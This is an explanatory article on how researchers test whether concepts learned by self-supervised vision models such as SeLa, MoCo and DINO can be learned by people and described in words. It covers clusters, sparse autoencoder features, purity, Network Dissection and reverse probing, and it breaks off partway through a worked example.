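# Measuring whether concepts learned by self-supervised vision models can be described in words

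## Concepts learned without labels, and what it means to describe them

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on images without human labels or captions, using a task made from the images themselves. A vision model trained this way learns to treat some images as alike and others as different, forming many groups. Some of these groups match the categories of an existing labelled dataset, but many do not, although a person may still feel that the images in them belong together. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, proposed measuring how well people can learn such a group from a handful of examples and how well a short description can replace those examples.

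Engineers train a self-supervised model without giving it a list of things to recognise, so they have no list to consult afterwards and must measure the groupings it has learned to find out what it recognises.

### How a network learns from images alone

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of colour values. Comparing two photographs value by value is of little use, because a slight movement of the camera changes almost all the values. A neural network turns the grid into a representation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) or a set of vectors. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, write this as $x = \Phi(I)$, where $I$ is the image, $\Phi$ the network and $x$ a vector of $D$ numbers. $D$ is 2,048 for ResNet-50, a widely used older design, and 384 for a small vision transformer. A vision transformer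 cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors plus the whole-image vector.

An observer can seldom learn much from a single number in these vectors. Distances between vectors are more useful. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A cluster is a group of images whose vectors lie close together.

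Training determines which images end up close together. In supervised training, people first give every picture one of $K$ labels. A last layer, the classification head, turns $x$ into $K$ scores, and the training program adjusts the network until the correct label tends to get the highest score. The standard dataset for this is ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A self-supervised model gets its correct answers from a pretext task instead. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* that the task is called a pretext because it is of no real interest, and the network solves it only to learn a good representation. In the survey *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, Scardecchia (2025) sorts these tasks into those that train a network to tell images or groups of images apart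 and those that damage a single image and train a network to recover what is missing.

MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, belongs to contrastive learning. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. The network must then give the two versions similar vectors, and give different photographs dissimilar ones. Let $q$ be the vector of one version, $k_+$ the vector of the other, and $k_0, \dots, k_n$ a pool that contains $k_+$ and $n$ vectors from other photographs. The loss to minimise is

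$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+ / \tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_i / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$, a constant set to 0.07 in MoCo, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. This is the loss of a classifier that has to pick the one matching picture out of $n + 1$. Nothing in it refers to a category, and any grouping of different photographs is a by-product.

SeLa (for self-labelling), the method of Asano and colleagues, directly assigns images to clusters, each labelled only with a number. It alternates between training the network to predict each image's current label and reassigning the labels to fit the network's predictions. Without a constraint, the procedure could put every image under one label and always predict that label, which would be useless. SeLa prevents this by requiring clusters of equal size. With the 3,000 clusters that Laina and colleagues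 used for ImageNet, each cluster contains about 427 images. The size of a cluster therefore does not indicate how common its subject is.

In self-distillation, a network learns to imitate an averaged copy of its own earlier states. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced a version called DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. The averaged copy, called the teacher, receives large crops of a photograph, while the network being trained, called the student, receives both large and small crops. The student's output for one crop has to match the teacher's output for a different one. For example, the student's output for a dog's ear may have to match the teacher's output for the whole dog. *DINOv2* (2023) extended the approach to larger models and a large curated collection of images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model of 6.7 billion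 parameters on a combination of this task and a second one, in which the student predicts the vectors of image patches it did not receive.

Masked reconstruction trains a network without comparing images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75% of an image's patches (147 of 196) and train an encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. They then discard the decoder and keep the encoder, whose output is the representation. They hide so many patches because a network could restore a few missing ones by extending the surrounding lines and textures, with little need to represent what the picture shows.

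People still influence what these models learn. Whoever chooses the crops and colour changes for MoCo or DINO also chooses which differences between pictures the network should disregard. The choice of pictures matters too. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. They used clustering to thin one part to 1,689 million images, selected another part for its resemblance to existing research datasets, and then added several whole datasets, including ImageNet. One training step in ten used only ImageNet pictures. The model never received their labels, but people had gathered the pictures category by category, so some trace of the category list may well reach the model through them. Although these models are trained without labels, it would therefore be too strong to say that they are trained without human categories.

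### Why CLIP is a different case

Some vision models learn from images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image–text pairs and adjusts the networks to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion mismatched ones. After training, CLIP can compare an image with any phrase. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vector for each candidate category name and choosing the most similar.

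Researchers have used terms for types of supervision loosely. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier methods that learned from images paired with text, which their inventors described as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. Siméoni and colleagues class CLIP as weakly supervised because its training signal comes from text that people attached to the images. If self-supervised learning means training on images alone, CLIP is not self-supervised.

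This difference matters for studying describability because words shaped CLIP's representation from the first training step. They also shaped its training set, since the team searched for images using 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. If CLIP's groupings prove easy to put into words, the captions are an obvious possible explanation. MoCo and DINO train without captions, so when one of their groupings fits a short phrase, the fit needs another explanation. These models also have no text network of their own that could be used to find the phrase.

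### Groupings that arrive without names

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of outputs that people name before training. Caron and colleagues object that such labels often reduce the contents of a picture to "a single concept selected from a predefined set". But the names make the classifier easier to explain. When the output for "volleyball" is high on a photograph, we already know what the output stands for and only have to find the evidence that led to it, such as the ball, the net or the posture of the players. Attribution heatmaps help with this by marking the parts of an image responsible for an output.

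A self-supervised model groups images without labels, so any name for a group comes afterwards. In the 2020 study, one SeLa cluster contains indoor volleyball matches and another contains matches on the beach. ImageNet has no category for beach volleyball, so both would fall under its label "volleyball". Laina and colleagues observe that methods that name clusters using the labels of an annotated dataset would probably call both "volleyball" and miss what separates them.

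Looking up labels can also give a name that is plainly off. Another SeLa cluster consists of pictures of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the label that occurs most often among these pictures is "bassinet", because ImageNet's annotators were recording the cot. (How to measure the overlap between a cluster and a set of labels, by purity or by simple classifiers called probes, is a subject of its own.)

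Even a better name is a hypothesis about which other images belong to the cluster, and a test on new images can refute it. Someone who looks through the second volleyball cluster will say "beach volleyball", and may be right, but "people on sand", "outdoor sport in bright sun" and "players in swimwear" could fit the same pictures about equally well. The four names differ in which new photographs they cover. A picture of beach football, for instance, fits "people on sand" but not "beach volleyball".

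There is also no reason to expect one correct set of groupings. Asano and colleagues note that the same objects can form equally good clusters by colour, size, type or viewpoint, and they let SeLa learn several clusterings at once on top of a shared representation. Researchers have some choice in which of these they try to name.

### Concept, learnability and describability

In this line of work, a concept is a set of images or image regions that a model treats alike, whether or not the set has a name. For whole images, Laina and colleagues define a concept as $\{x : \phi_c(x) = 1\}$, the set of images $x$ for which a function $\phi_c$ that the model has learned returns 1 rather than 0. The function may record whether an image belongs to a SeLa cluster or to a cluster that a separate algorithm finds among MoCo's vectors, or whether a single unit (one coordinate of the representation) exceeds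 a threshold. A feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation down into many separate parts, can be used in the same way.

The definition is deliberately broad. It allows sets that no human could make sense of, so people have to try to interpret a given set to find out whether it is one of these.

Learnability, which the 2020 study also calls semantic coherence, is how accurately people recognise new members of a concept after seeing examples. A participant looks at some pictures from the cluster, then picks which of two new pictures belongs to it. Describability is how accurately people do the same task when given a short description instead of the examples. Describability can be low because the pictures have little in common or because the description is poorly written. If people succeed with the examples but fail with the description, the description is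 more likely to be the problem.

The two properties usually go together, but a concept can have either one without the other. One SeLa cluster contains images of things made of felt. People may recognise the material easily, yet the automatic system in the 2020 study, which built its descriptions from captions for single images, described the cluster as "tennis ball". Such systems train on captions that name objects far more often than textures or patterns, so the system named the most prominent object. A person did describe the cluster as "felt material", so the example shows that one method can fail to describe an easily seen concept, but not that the concept can't be put into words.

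By contrast, some clusters contain poor-quality photographs of many different subjects. For one of these, participants found the description "low quality photo" more informative than a few examples. This is probably because people who see a blurred bird, a blurred car and a blurred face first look for a shared subject, and the description makes that unnecessary.

Earlier studies relied on human judgment rather than a test. Annotators looked at a set of images, judged whether the images shared a visual concept and, if they thought so, named it. Laina and colleagues object that the answers are subjective, even when averaged over several annotators. People presumably differ in how much likeness they require before they call a set meaningful. The more serious objection is that the procedure doesn't check the name. An annotator can supply a sensible word for a set that the model grouped on some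 other basis, and the word will be recorded as an explanation. Laina and colleagues point to a similar failure with attribution heatmaps, where several methods that people tend to prefer for their looks do not describe the network accurately.

In the forced choice between two pictures, the model's grouping determines the right answer. A participant who is confident but mistaken therefore scores badly, while one who recognizes felt but cannot think of the word scores well. The score also depends on the wrong picture in each pair. Suppose a participant is given only the description "volleyball" and must pick the picture that belongs to the beach volleyball cluster. The description is enough if the other picture shows a teapot, but if it shows an indoor volleyball match, the participant has to guess and will be right about half the time.

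## Choosing which concepts to test

Before running a test like this, a researcher has to decide which sets of images to run it on, and a vision model offers far more of them than anyone could test. With the collection of images $\mathcal{X}$ and the representation $\Phi(I)$ written in, Laina and colleagues' definition of a concept reads

$$\mathcal{X}_c = \{I \in \mathcal{X} : \phi_c(\Phi(I)) = 1\}$$

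The definition of a concept includes the collection of images it is applied to. The same function picks out one set from a collection of bird photographs and a different set from holiday snapshots, and people may find the first easy to learn and the second baffling.

A concept belongs to one layer of one trained model, because $\Phi$ stands for the model up to whichever layer the researcher reads. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features across the layers of vision transformers during training and found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can change, mostly early in training.

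That leaves the yes/no function $\phi_c$. Researchers have built it from clusters, from single units and from the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Clusters

For SeLa, $\phi_c$ only has to check whether an image's cluster number is $c$. Laina and colleagues used the first of SeLa's ten clusterings. MoCo's vectors come without cluster numbers, so for MoCo they ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with $k$ set to 3,000 to match SeLa. K-means starts with $k$ points called centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. With $x = \Phi(I)$ and centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, the function is then

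$$\phi_c(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad c = \arg\min_j \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Clusters are convenient to test because every image belongs to exactly one, no threshold is needed, and a researcher can draw members at random, including untypical ones. But a photograph of a dog on a beach has to be assigned to either the dog cluster or the beach cluster, even if the representation encodes both.

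The number of clusters is a bigger problem, because the researcher chooses it and it determines how finely the images are divided. Laina and colleagues used three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, and they suspect this divided the images too finely. Some splitting was unavoidable with SeLa, because its clusters are all the same size and each holds only a third as many images as an average ImageNet category. Even a model that had recovered the ImageNet categories perfectly would have had to split each one into three.

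Some splits between clusters make sense to people. For example, SeLa separates snow leopard portraits from full-body views. Other splits may follow no visible difference, in which case a participant who understands the subject will still fail to tell the cluster from its neighbour. Using too few clusters merges subjects that the representation keeps apart. Laina and colleagues call the right number an open question, so it would be sensible to repeat a test at two or three values of $k$ before drawing conclusions about the model.

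### Single units

A simpler function returns 1 when one coordinate of the representation exceeds a threshold, $x_j > t$. It requires no further training or random initialization, so two laboratories using the same model, images and threshold will get the same set.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, point out that one concept can also be spread over several units. A common explanation is superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, summarise as follows. A network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space. These directions can't all be perpendicular, and each unit ends up with contributions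 from many features.

Suppose a unit responds to both bicycles and spiders' webs. Participants who see ten of its images may not work out what the images have in common, although they would have learned either subject immediately on its own. Their low score would result from the decision to test a single unit, and would not show that the representation is hard to understand. Raising the activation threshold might leave only images of bicycles, but the unit would still respond more weakly to webs.

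### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these contributions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on the vectors of a finished vision model. It rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Stevens and colleagues use the encoder and decoder

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

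Here $x$ has $D$ numbers and $z$ has $m$, where $m$ is usually several times $D$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the model's vector space. The number $z_j$ is the amount of entry $j$ in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, whose second term pushes most of the numbers in $z$ to zero. A top-K autoencoder gets the same effect by keeping the $K$ largest numbers in $z$ and setting the rest to zero.

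For a small example, take $D = 3$, $m = 4$ and $K = 2$, with these entries:

$$w_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0), \quad w_3 = (0,\ 0,\ 1), \quad w_4 = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

For simplicity, this example assumes that the offsets are zero and the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each entry. For $x = (1.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$, the products are 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5. The top-K rule keeps the first two, so $z = (1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $\hat{x} = 1.0\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = (1.1,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, with a squared error of 0.01. The first unit of $x$ is 1.1, with 0.8 from feature 1 and 0.3 from feature 2. A threshold on that unit would mix the two features, which $z$ lists separately.

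*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that k-means and sparse autoencoders both approximate each vector by a dictionary multiplied by a code $z$. The k-means code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while a sparse autoencoder's code can have up to $K$ nonzero entries, so the dog on the beach can belong to a dog feature and a sand feature at once. An autoencoder trained on patch vectors also shows where in an image each feature is active. It can also find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, such as the perspective and depth features that *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists as active only for DINOv2.

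Turning a feature back into a yes/no function still requires a threshold, and "active at all" is often too low. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained top-K autoencoders with $K = 38$ and ten times as many features as vector dimensions, or 7,680 features for most of their models. An image of 196 patches then has up to 196 × 38 = 7,448 active entries, an average of nearly one active patch per feature. Some features are much rarer and some much more common, but a set defined as "every image in which the feature is active somewhere" could easily include much of the collection.

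### How far to trust a dictionary

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and the dictionary depends on them. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the entries one to one so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

$$S(W, W') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(w_i,\ w'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

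where $\pi$ ranges over all such pairings. Identical dictionaries score 1. For a top-K autoencoder on DINOv2 the score was about 0.5, lower than for classical methods such as k-means. Fel and colleagues read this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts surviving a new run and half being replaced. The average alone can't establish that, since it would also be 0.5 if every entry had a partner that was only half similar. Either way, when a researcher tests a hundred features from one run, the result is partly about DINOv2 and partly about that run.

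Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, which requires each dictionary entry to be, or lie close to, a weighted average of real data points. They reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that this constraint explains the stability. The archetypal runs all started from the same k-means centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random dictionaries.

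Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 patch vectors, measuring the distance between paired dictionaries as 1 minus their similarity. Ordinary autoencoders with random starts ended 0.433 apart, close to what Fel and colleagues had found. The archetypal version with its shared start ended 0.243 apart, but ordinary autoencoders that began from the same k-means centres ended only 0.068 apart. The experiment covered a single class of images, rabbits, with one group of settings, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data, though the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on them.

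Using the same starting point for each run is still useful because it lets a second laboratory recover nearly the same features. But only agreement between runs with different starting points would be evidence that the representation itself contains those features.

Dictionaries also contain dead features, which are never active on any image. A study has no images to show participants for these features, so a nominal dictionary size of 7,680 can overstate the number of concepts. Brzozowski and Chung mention that different rates of dead features may partly explain why earlier studies disagree on whether top-K autoencoders are more or less stable than those with a penalty term.

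Absorption, a fault that is harder to spot, occurs when an active specific feature suppresses the general feature that should accompany it. A feature for tennis might be active on courts and players but not on close-ups of rackets, because a racket feature is active there instead. People would call the concept "tennis" and be marked wrong whenever they picked a close-up of a racket. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied absorption in autoencoders trained on several vision encoders, including DINOv2. They also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. The number of features they could arrange into hierarchies changed little over three training runs, though the individual features could still have changed from run to run.

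Autoencoder features may not mean anything to people, because the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few entries. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models (including DINOv2) and three sets of images. The reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the vectors, but an automatic score of how well a text explanation predicts a feature's activity averaged at most 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, errors in the automatic captions probably lowered that score. The result is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningless, but better evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't make them meaningful. Järve and colleagues call autoencoder features "candidate" features, which seems right until people have been tested on them.

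### Which concepts to draw

Suppose a researcher has 7,680 features and can test only 100. If she draws them at random, she can estimate the proportion of the model's features that people can learn to within about 10 percentage points. For a fixed number of answers, it is usually better to ask about many features than to ask about a few repeatedly. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that the number of features mattered more for a stable score per model than the number of trials on each feature.

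Researchers usually filter features before sampling them at random, which can considerably change what the test measures. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random after removing dead features, features active on more than 0.1% of images, and features with over 20% of their activation on the background. One ImageNet category makes up about 0.1% of the dataset, so the second filter would remove a feature active on every dog. The third would remove features for sky and grass. These filters suited the study's purpose of comparing ways to explain fine details, but a score from such a sample would be weak evidence about whether words can describe broad concepts or scenery.

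Laina and colleagues sampled by purity, which measures how far the images of a cluster share one ImageNet label. They divided the range from 0.3 to 1 into seven bands and tested ten clusters from each, for SeLa and for MoCo. This shows how learnability changes as clusters move away from the familiar labels, and it guarantees some clusters at every level. It doesn't directly give the model's average, because the bands may hold very different numbers of clusters. If band $b$ holds $N_b$ of the $N$ clusters and people score $L_b$ on it, the average over all the bands is

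$$L = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N} L_b$$

If people score 70% on one band of clusters and 98% on another, the simple mean is 84%. But if four fifths of the clusters are in the first band, the correct average, weighted by the number of clusters in each band, is 75.6%. Neither figure would include clusters below the lowest band.

A third way is to choose the concepts that matter most to a classifier. Colin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's representation to predict ImageNet labels. They took one image for each of 559 broader classes behind those labels and picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction on each image, leaving out features active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model but only 500 to 1,300 different features, since one feature could be among the top three for several images.

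The sample shows whether people can understand the features that support ImageNet classification. It allows a fair comparison of models because it uses the same images for every model. But it also makes the choice of features depend on labels, which self-supervised models are trained without. For example, a feature that separates beach volleyball from indoor volleyball doesn't help a classifier whose only label is "volleyball", so the sample will rarely include it.

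Some published examples are just the clearest features, chosen without a sampling rule, which is fine for an illustration but not for a measurement. If people score 95% on half of a model's features and 50% on the rest by guessing, the true average is 72.5%, but a researcher who tests only features that look clear to her will report something near 95%. The inflation is worse if she picks the features by their scores in a small trial and then reports those same scores, since some of them will have been high by luck. She can remove the effect of luck by collecting new answers for the chosen features, but the result will still apply only to clear ones.

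### What the strongest images leave out

Researchers usually show people a chosen feature using the images that activate it most. These images may cover only a tiny part of the concept. If a feature is active on 2,000 images, the top nine are less than 0.5% of them, and the images that activate it more weakly may show a different subject.

Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to pictures of Brazil, and they searched DINOv2 for a similar one. They found a feature that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazil. Checking the top images kept them from mislabelling the feature as "Brazil". But someone who had started with those images would have labelled it "lamp" and had no reason to expect it to be active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro. The top images also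 depend on which collection is searched.

Two concepts can have the same top images while their activations on all other images are uncorrelated. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) warn of this in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* when comparing a concept in one model with its closest match in another. A description based on the top images would fit both concepts equally well, so a reader could not tell which one it described.

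The images that activate a feature most strongly may share several properties. If every top image shows a bird with dark, closely spaced stripes, the feature could stand for the colour, the stripes or their spacing. Gu and colleagues measured how much it helps to see images with low activation as well. They had a multimodal language model predict which of two similar images activated a feature more strongly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3% with top images alone and 73.0% with low-activation images added. On ImageNet, where the categories differ more, it rose only from 74.7% to 76.9%. People might gain more or less than the model did.

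Laina and colleagues avoided the problem for clusters by drawing both the examples and the correct answers at random from the whole cluster. A researcher can do something similar for an autoencoder feature by dividing the images that activate it into bands, from weak to strong activation, and sampling from each. Scores will probably be lower than with only the top images, but they will apply to the whole concept.

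A reader needs the following details to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- the model, including the exact trained version;
- the layer, and whether the vectors are for whole images or patches;
- the number of clusters or the dictionary size, with $K$, the random seed, the type of starting dictionary and the number of dead features where they apply;
- the sampling rule, including any filters, the threshold for membership and the range of activations from which the images came;
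- the image set used to build the concepts, and the one used to test them if it was different.

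## Comparing concepts with existing labels

After choosing concepts, a researcher can compare them with existing labels before recruiting anyone. Every ImageNet training photograph already has a label, so the comparison takes little more than computing time. If a concept closely matches a label, the researcher learns that it corresponds to a familiar category. If no label matches, the researcher learns much less, because the people who created the labels did not have the model's groupings in mind.

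### Purity

Laina and colleagues compute purity, the extent to which a cluster's images share one label, from the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. If a fraction $p_i$ of the images has label $i$, then

$$\Pi(\mathcal{X}_c) = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{1000} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when all the images have the same label, which gives a purity of 1. It is $\log 1000$ when all 1,000 labels are equally common, which gives 0. For $n$ equally common labels, $H = \log n$. An even mix of two labels therefore scores 1 − 0.693/6.908 = 0.90, and an even mix of ten scores 0.67. A purity of 0.5 corresponds to $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, equally common labels, and a purity of 0.3 to about 126. (The paper writes $\log K$ and uses $K$ both for the 1,000 labels and for the 3,000 clusters, but only the number of labels gives a scale that starts at 0.)

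Purity depends on how all the labels in a cluster are distributed, not just on the share of the most common one. If half the images in a cluster are labelled "volleyball" and the other half all have one other label, its purity is 0.90. If the other half are instead spread evenly over 50 other labels, its purity is 0.62. A cluster of 427 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet would have a purity of about 0.16 rather than 0, because 427 photographs cannot cover 1,000 labels evenly.

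The formula treats every pair of labels as equally different. ImageNet has more than a hundred labels for dog breeds, but Laina and colleagues noticed that SeLa and MoCo tend to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity or pose instead of by breed. A cluster of dogs asleep indoors, with 32 breeds in equal numbers, would have a purity of 0.5, the same as a cluster of 32 unrelated kinds of object in equal numbers.

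The cluster of babies, whose most common label is "bassinet", shows a different problem. A photograph of a baby could just as easily be labelled "crib", "bib" or "diaper", which are also ImageNet categories. A cluster containing only photographs of babies, spread evenly over five such labels, would have a purity of 0.77. The actual cluster had intermediate purity, and people found it easy to learn and describe, as they did most such clusters. Conversely, a cluster of only "bassinet" photographs, half of them showing empty cots, would have a purity of 1, but a participant who took it to be about babies would often be wrong.

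Purity is also unaffected by the images that a cluster leaves out. A cluster of snow leopard portraits can have a purity of 1 while omitting every full-body view. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, reaching 1 when each image has its own cluster, so comparing two models by purity makes sense only when they have the same number of clusters.

Researchers often compare whole clusterings using mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's group in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. Adjusted normalised mutual information puts this on a scale up to 100 and subtracts the score expected from random groupings. On this scale, Laina and colleagues found 40.7 between SeLa and ImageNet's labels, 37.3 between MoCo and the labels, and 44.0 between SeLa and MoCo. The two models' clusterings agreed more with each other than either did with ImageNet's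 labels, even when Laina and colleagues divided MoCo's vectors into 1,000 clusters to match the number of labels in ImageNet.

Both models learned from the same photographs, so their agreement could partly reflect shared training and does not establish that they discovered the same real categories. The agreement also depends on the measure. By the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of images that two clusterings treat in the same way, SeLa agrees less with the 1,000 MoCo clusters (6.8) than with the ImageNet labels (8.3).

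### Network Dissection

Purity works with whole images and one label for each. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares single units with labelled parts of images. The team used a collection called Broden, in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, many of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program marks the regions $A$ where the unit's activation exceeds a high threshold. It then compares them with the regions $M_c$ that annotators marked with label $c$:

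$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |A \cap M_c|}{\sum |A \cup M_c|}$$

Both sums run over all the images. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two regions share 500, the overlap is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The unit takes the name of the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is so low that, if the two regions were equal in size, a unit could count as a lamp detector with only about 8% of its active region on lamps.

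Bau and colleagues applied the method to supervised networks and to early self-supervised ones, which had learned from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles and colouring black-and-white photographs. The self-supervised networks had many units that matched textures but relatively few that matched objects, which was early evidence that the training task affects which nameable units a network forms. But the networks were small and newer methods have replaced those tasks, so the result is a poor guide to MoCo or DINO.

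The fixed vocabulary remains a problem. A unit that matches no label may respond to nothing people could recognise, or to something the annotators did not mark, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score. A unit that matches a label may still get a name that is too broad, as happened with the two volleyball clusters. Later methods use CLIP to choose among many more phrases, but researchers still use annotated datasets to score sparse autoencoder features.

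### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a label from a representation. The researcher freezes the model, computes the vector $x$ for each labelled image, and trains one set of weights $w_i$ and one offset $b_i$ for each label. The probe then predicts the label with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Researchers usually evaluate a self-supervised model by training a probe, a classifier that predicts labels from the model's representations, and measuring its accuracy on new images. Caron and colleagues, for instance, report 80.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories for a version of DINO. The probe has to be simple for its accuracy to reflect the quality of the representation. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) point out in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* that, without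 such a restriction, the best possible probe would take the raw image as its input.

Linear probes are good at predicting how useful a model will be. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) compared 26 self-supervised models on eleven datasets that differed from the training data. On average, the best predictors of how the models would rank were linear probes and nearest-neighbour probes, which give an image the label of the most similar labelled images. *Characterizing Vision Backbones for Dense Prediction with Dense Attentive Probing* used a more elaborate probe that makes predictions for each part of an image. It found that DINOv2 performed best of the 18 models tested, which included models that had learned from language.

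A probe can score highly on a label even if the model does not group images by that label. Suppose the vectors for all pictures of cats form one continuous cloud, with snow leopards at one end. A probe could draw a line across the cloud and identify snow leopards accurately, although they do not form a separate cluster. Probes also test only the labels the researcher chooses, so a probe for "bassinet" may not reveal that the model has a cluster of babies, whether the probe succeeds or fails. Laina and colleagues asked what such clusters imply for using ImageNet probe accuracy to judge models, but they left the question to future work.

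Separate probes can also miss concepts that combine labels. A model might group red apples together without grouping all red things or all apples. A researcher could train a probe for "red apple", but most combinations of labels are too rare to give reliable results. Averaging the accuracies of many probes into one score is not a natural solution either, because some labels are harder to predict than others.

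### Turning the probe around

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi used a reverse probe, which predicts an image's cluster from all of its labels. If the labels are enough to predict the cluster, people can describe the model's grouping in terms they already use.

They start from the mutual information between the representation and the labels. On its own this would be a poor measure, because no processing of an image can add information about its labels. The raw pixels would score at least as high as any representation. They therefore restrict what counts as information in the representation by quantising it, which means replacing each vector with the number of its k-means cluster. Let $c$ be the cluster of an image and $y$ a list of zeros and ones that records which labels apply to it. Then

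$$\mathrm{MI}(c;\,y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the cluster before anyone looks at the labels, and it follows from the cluster sizes. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. To compute this exactly, one would need the true probability $p(c \mid y)$ of each cluster for every combination of labels, and most combinations occur too rarely to estimate it. So they train a linear classifier that gives its own probabilities $q(c \mid y)$ and use its cross-entropy loss instead:

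$$H(c \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(c \mid y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(c \mid y)\big]$$

The inequality holds because wrong probabilities can only increase the average loss. Putting the two lines together gives

$$\mathrm{MI}(c;\,y) \;\ge\; H(c) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(c \mid y)\big]$$

For 1,000 clusters of equal size, $H(c) = \ln 1000 = 6.91$ nats. If the classifier's loss is 2.00 nats, the labels supply at least 4.91 nats of information about the cluster, or 71% of the total. The true figure may be higher, since a better classifier might have a lower loss. The loss has to come from images that the classifier did not train on, because the classifier could memorise its training images and make the information look greater than it is.

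Mutual information rises with the number of clusters, so a comparison between models should use the same number for each. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi tried values from 500 to 3,000 and found that the models' ranking stayed mostly the same from 1,000 upwards.

### Red and blue squares and circles

They illustrate the difference with a dataset of red and blue squares and circles. Suppose that a model turns each picture into two numbers, and that the pictures form four tight clusters of equal size:

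| Picture | Position |
|---|---|
| Red square | (−1, 1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) |
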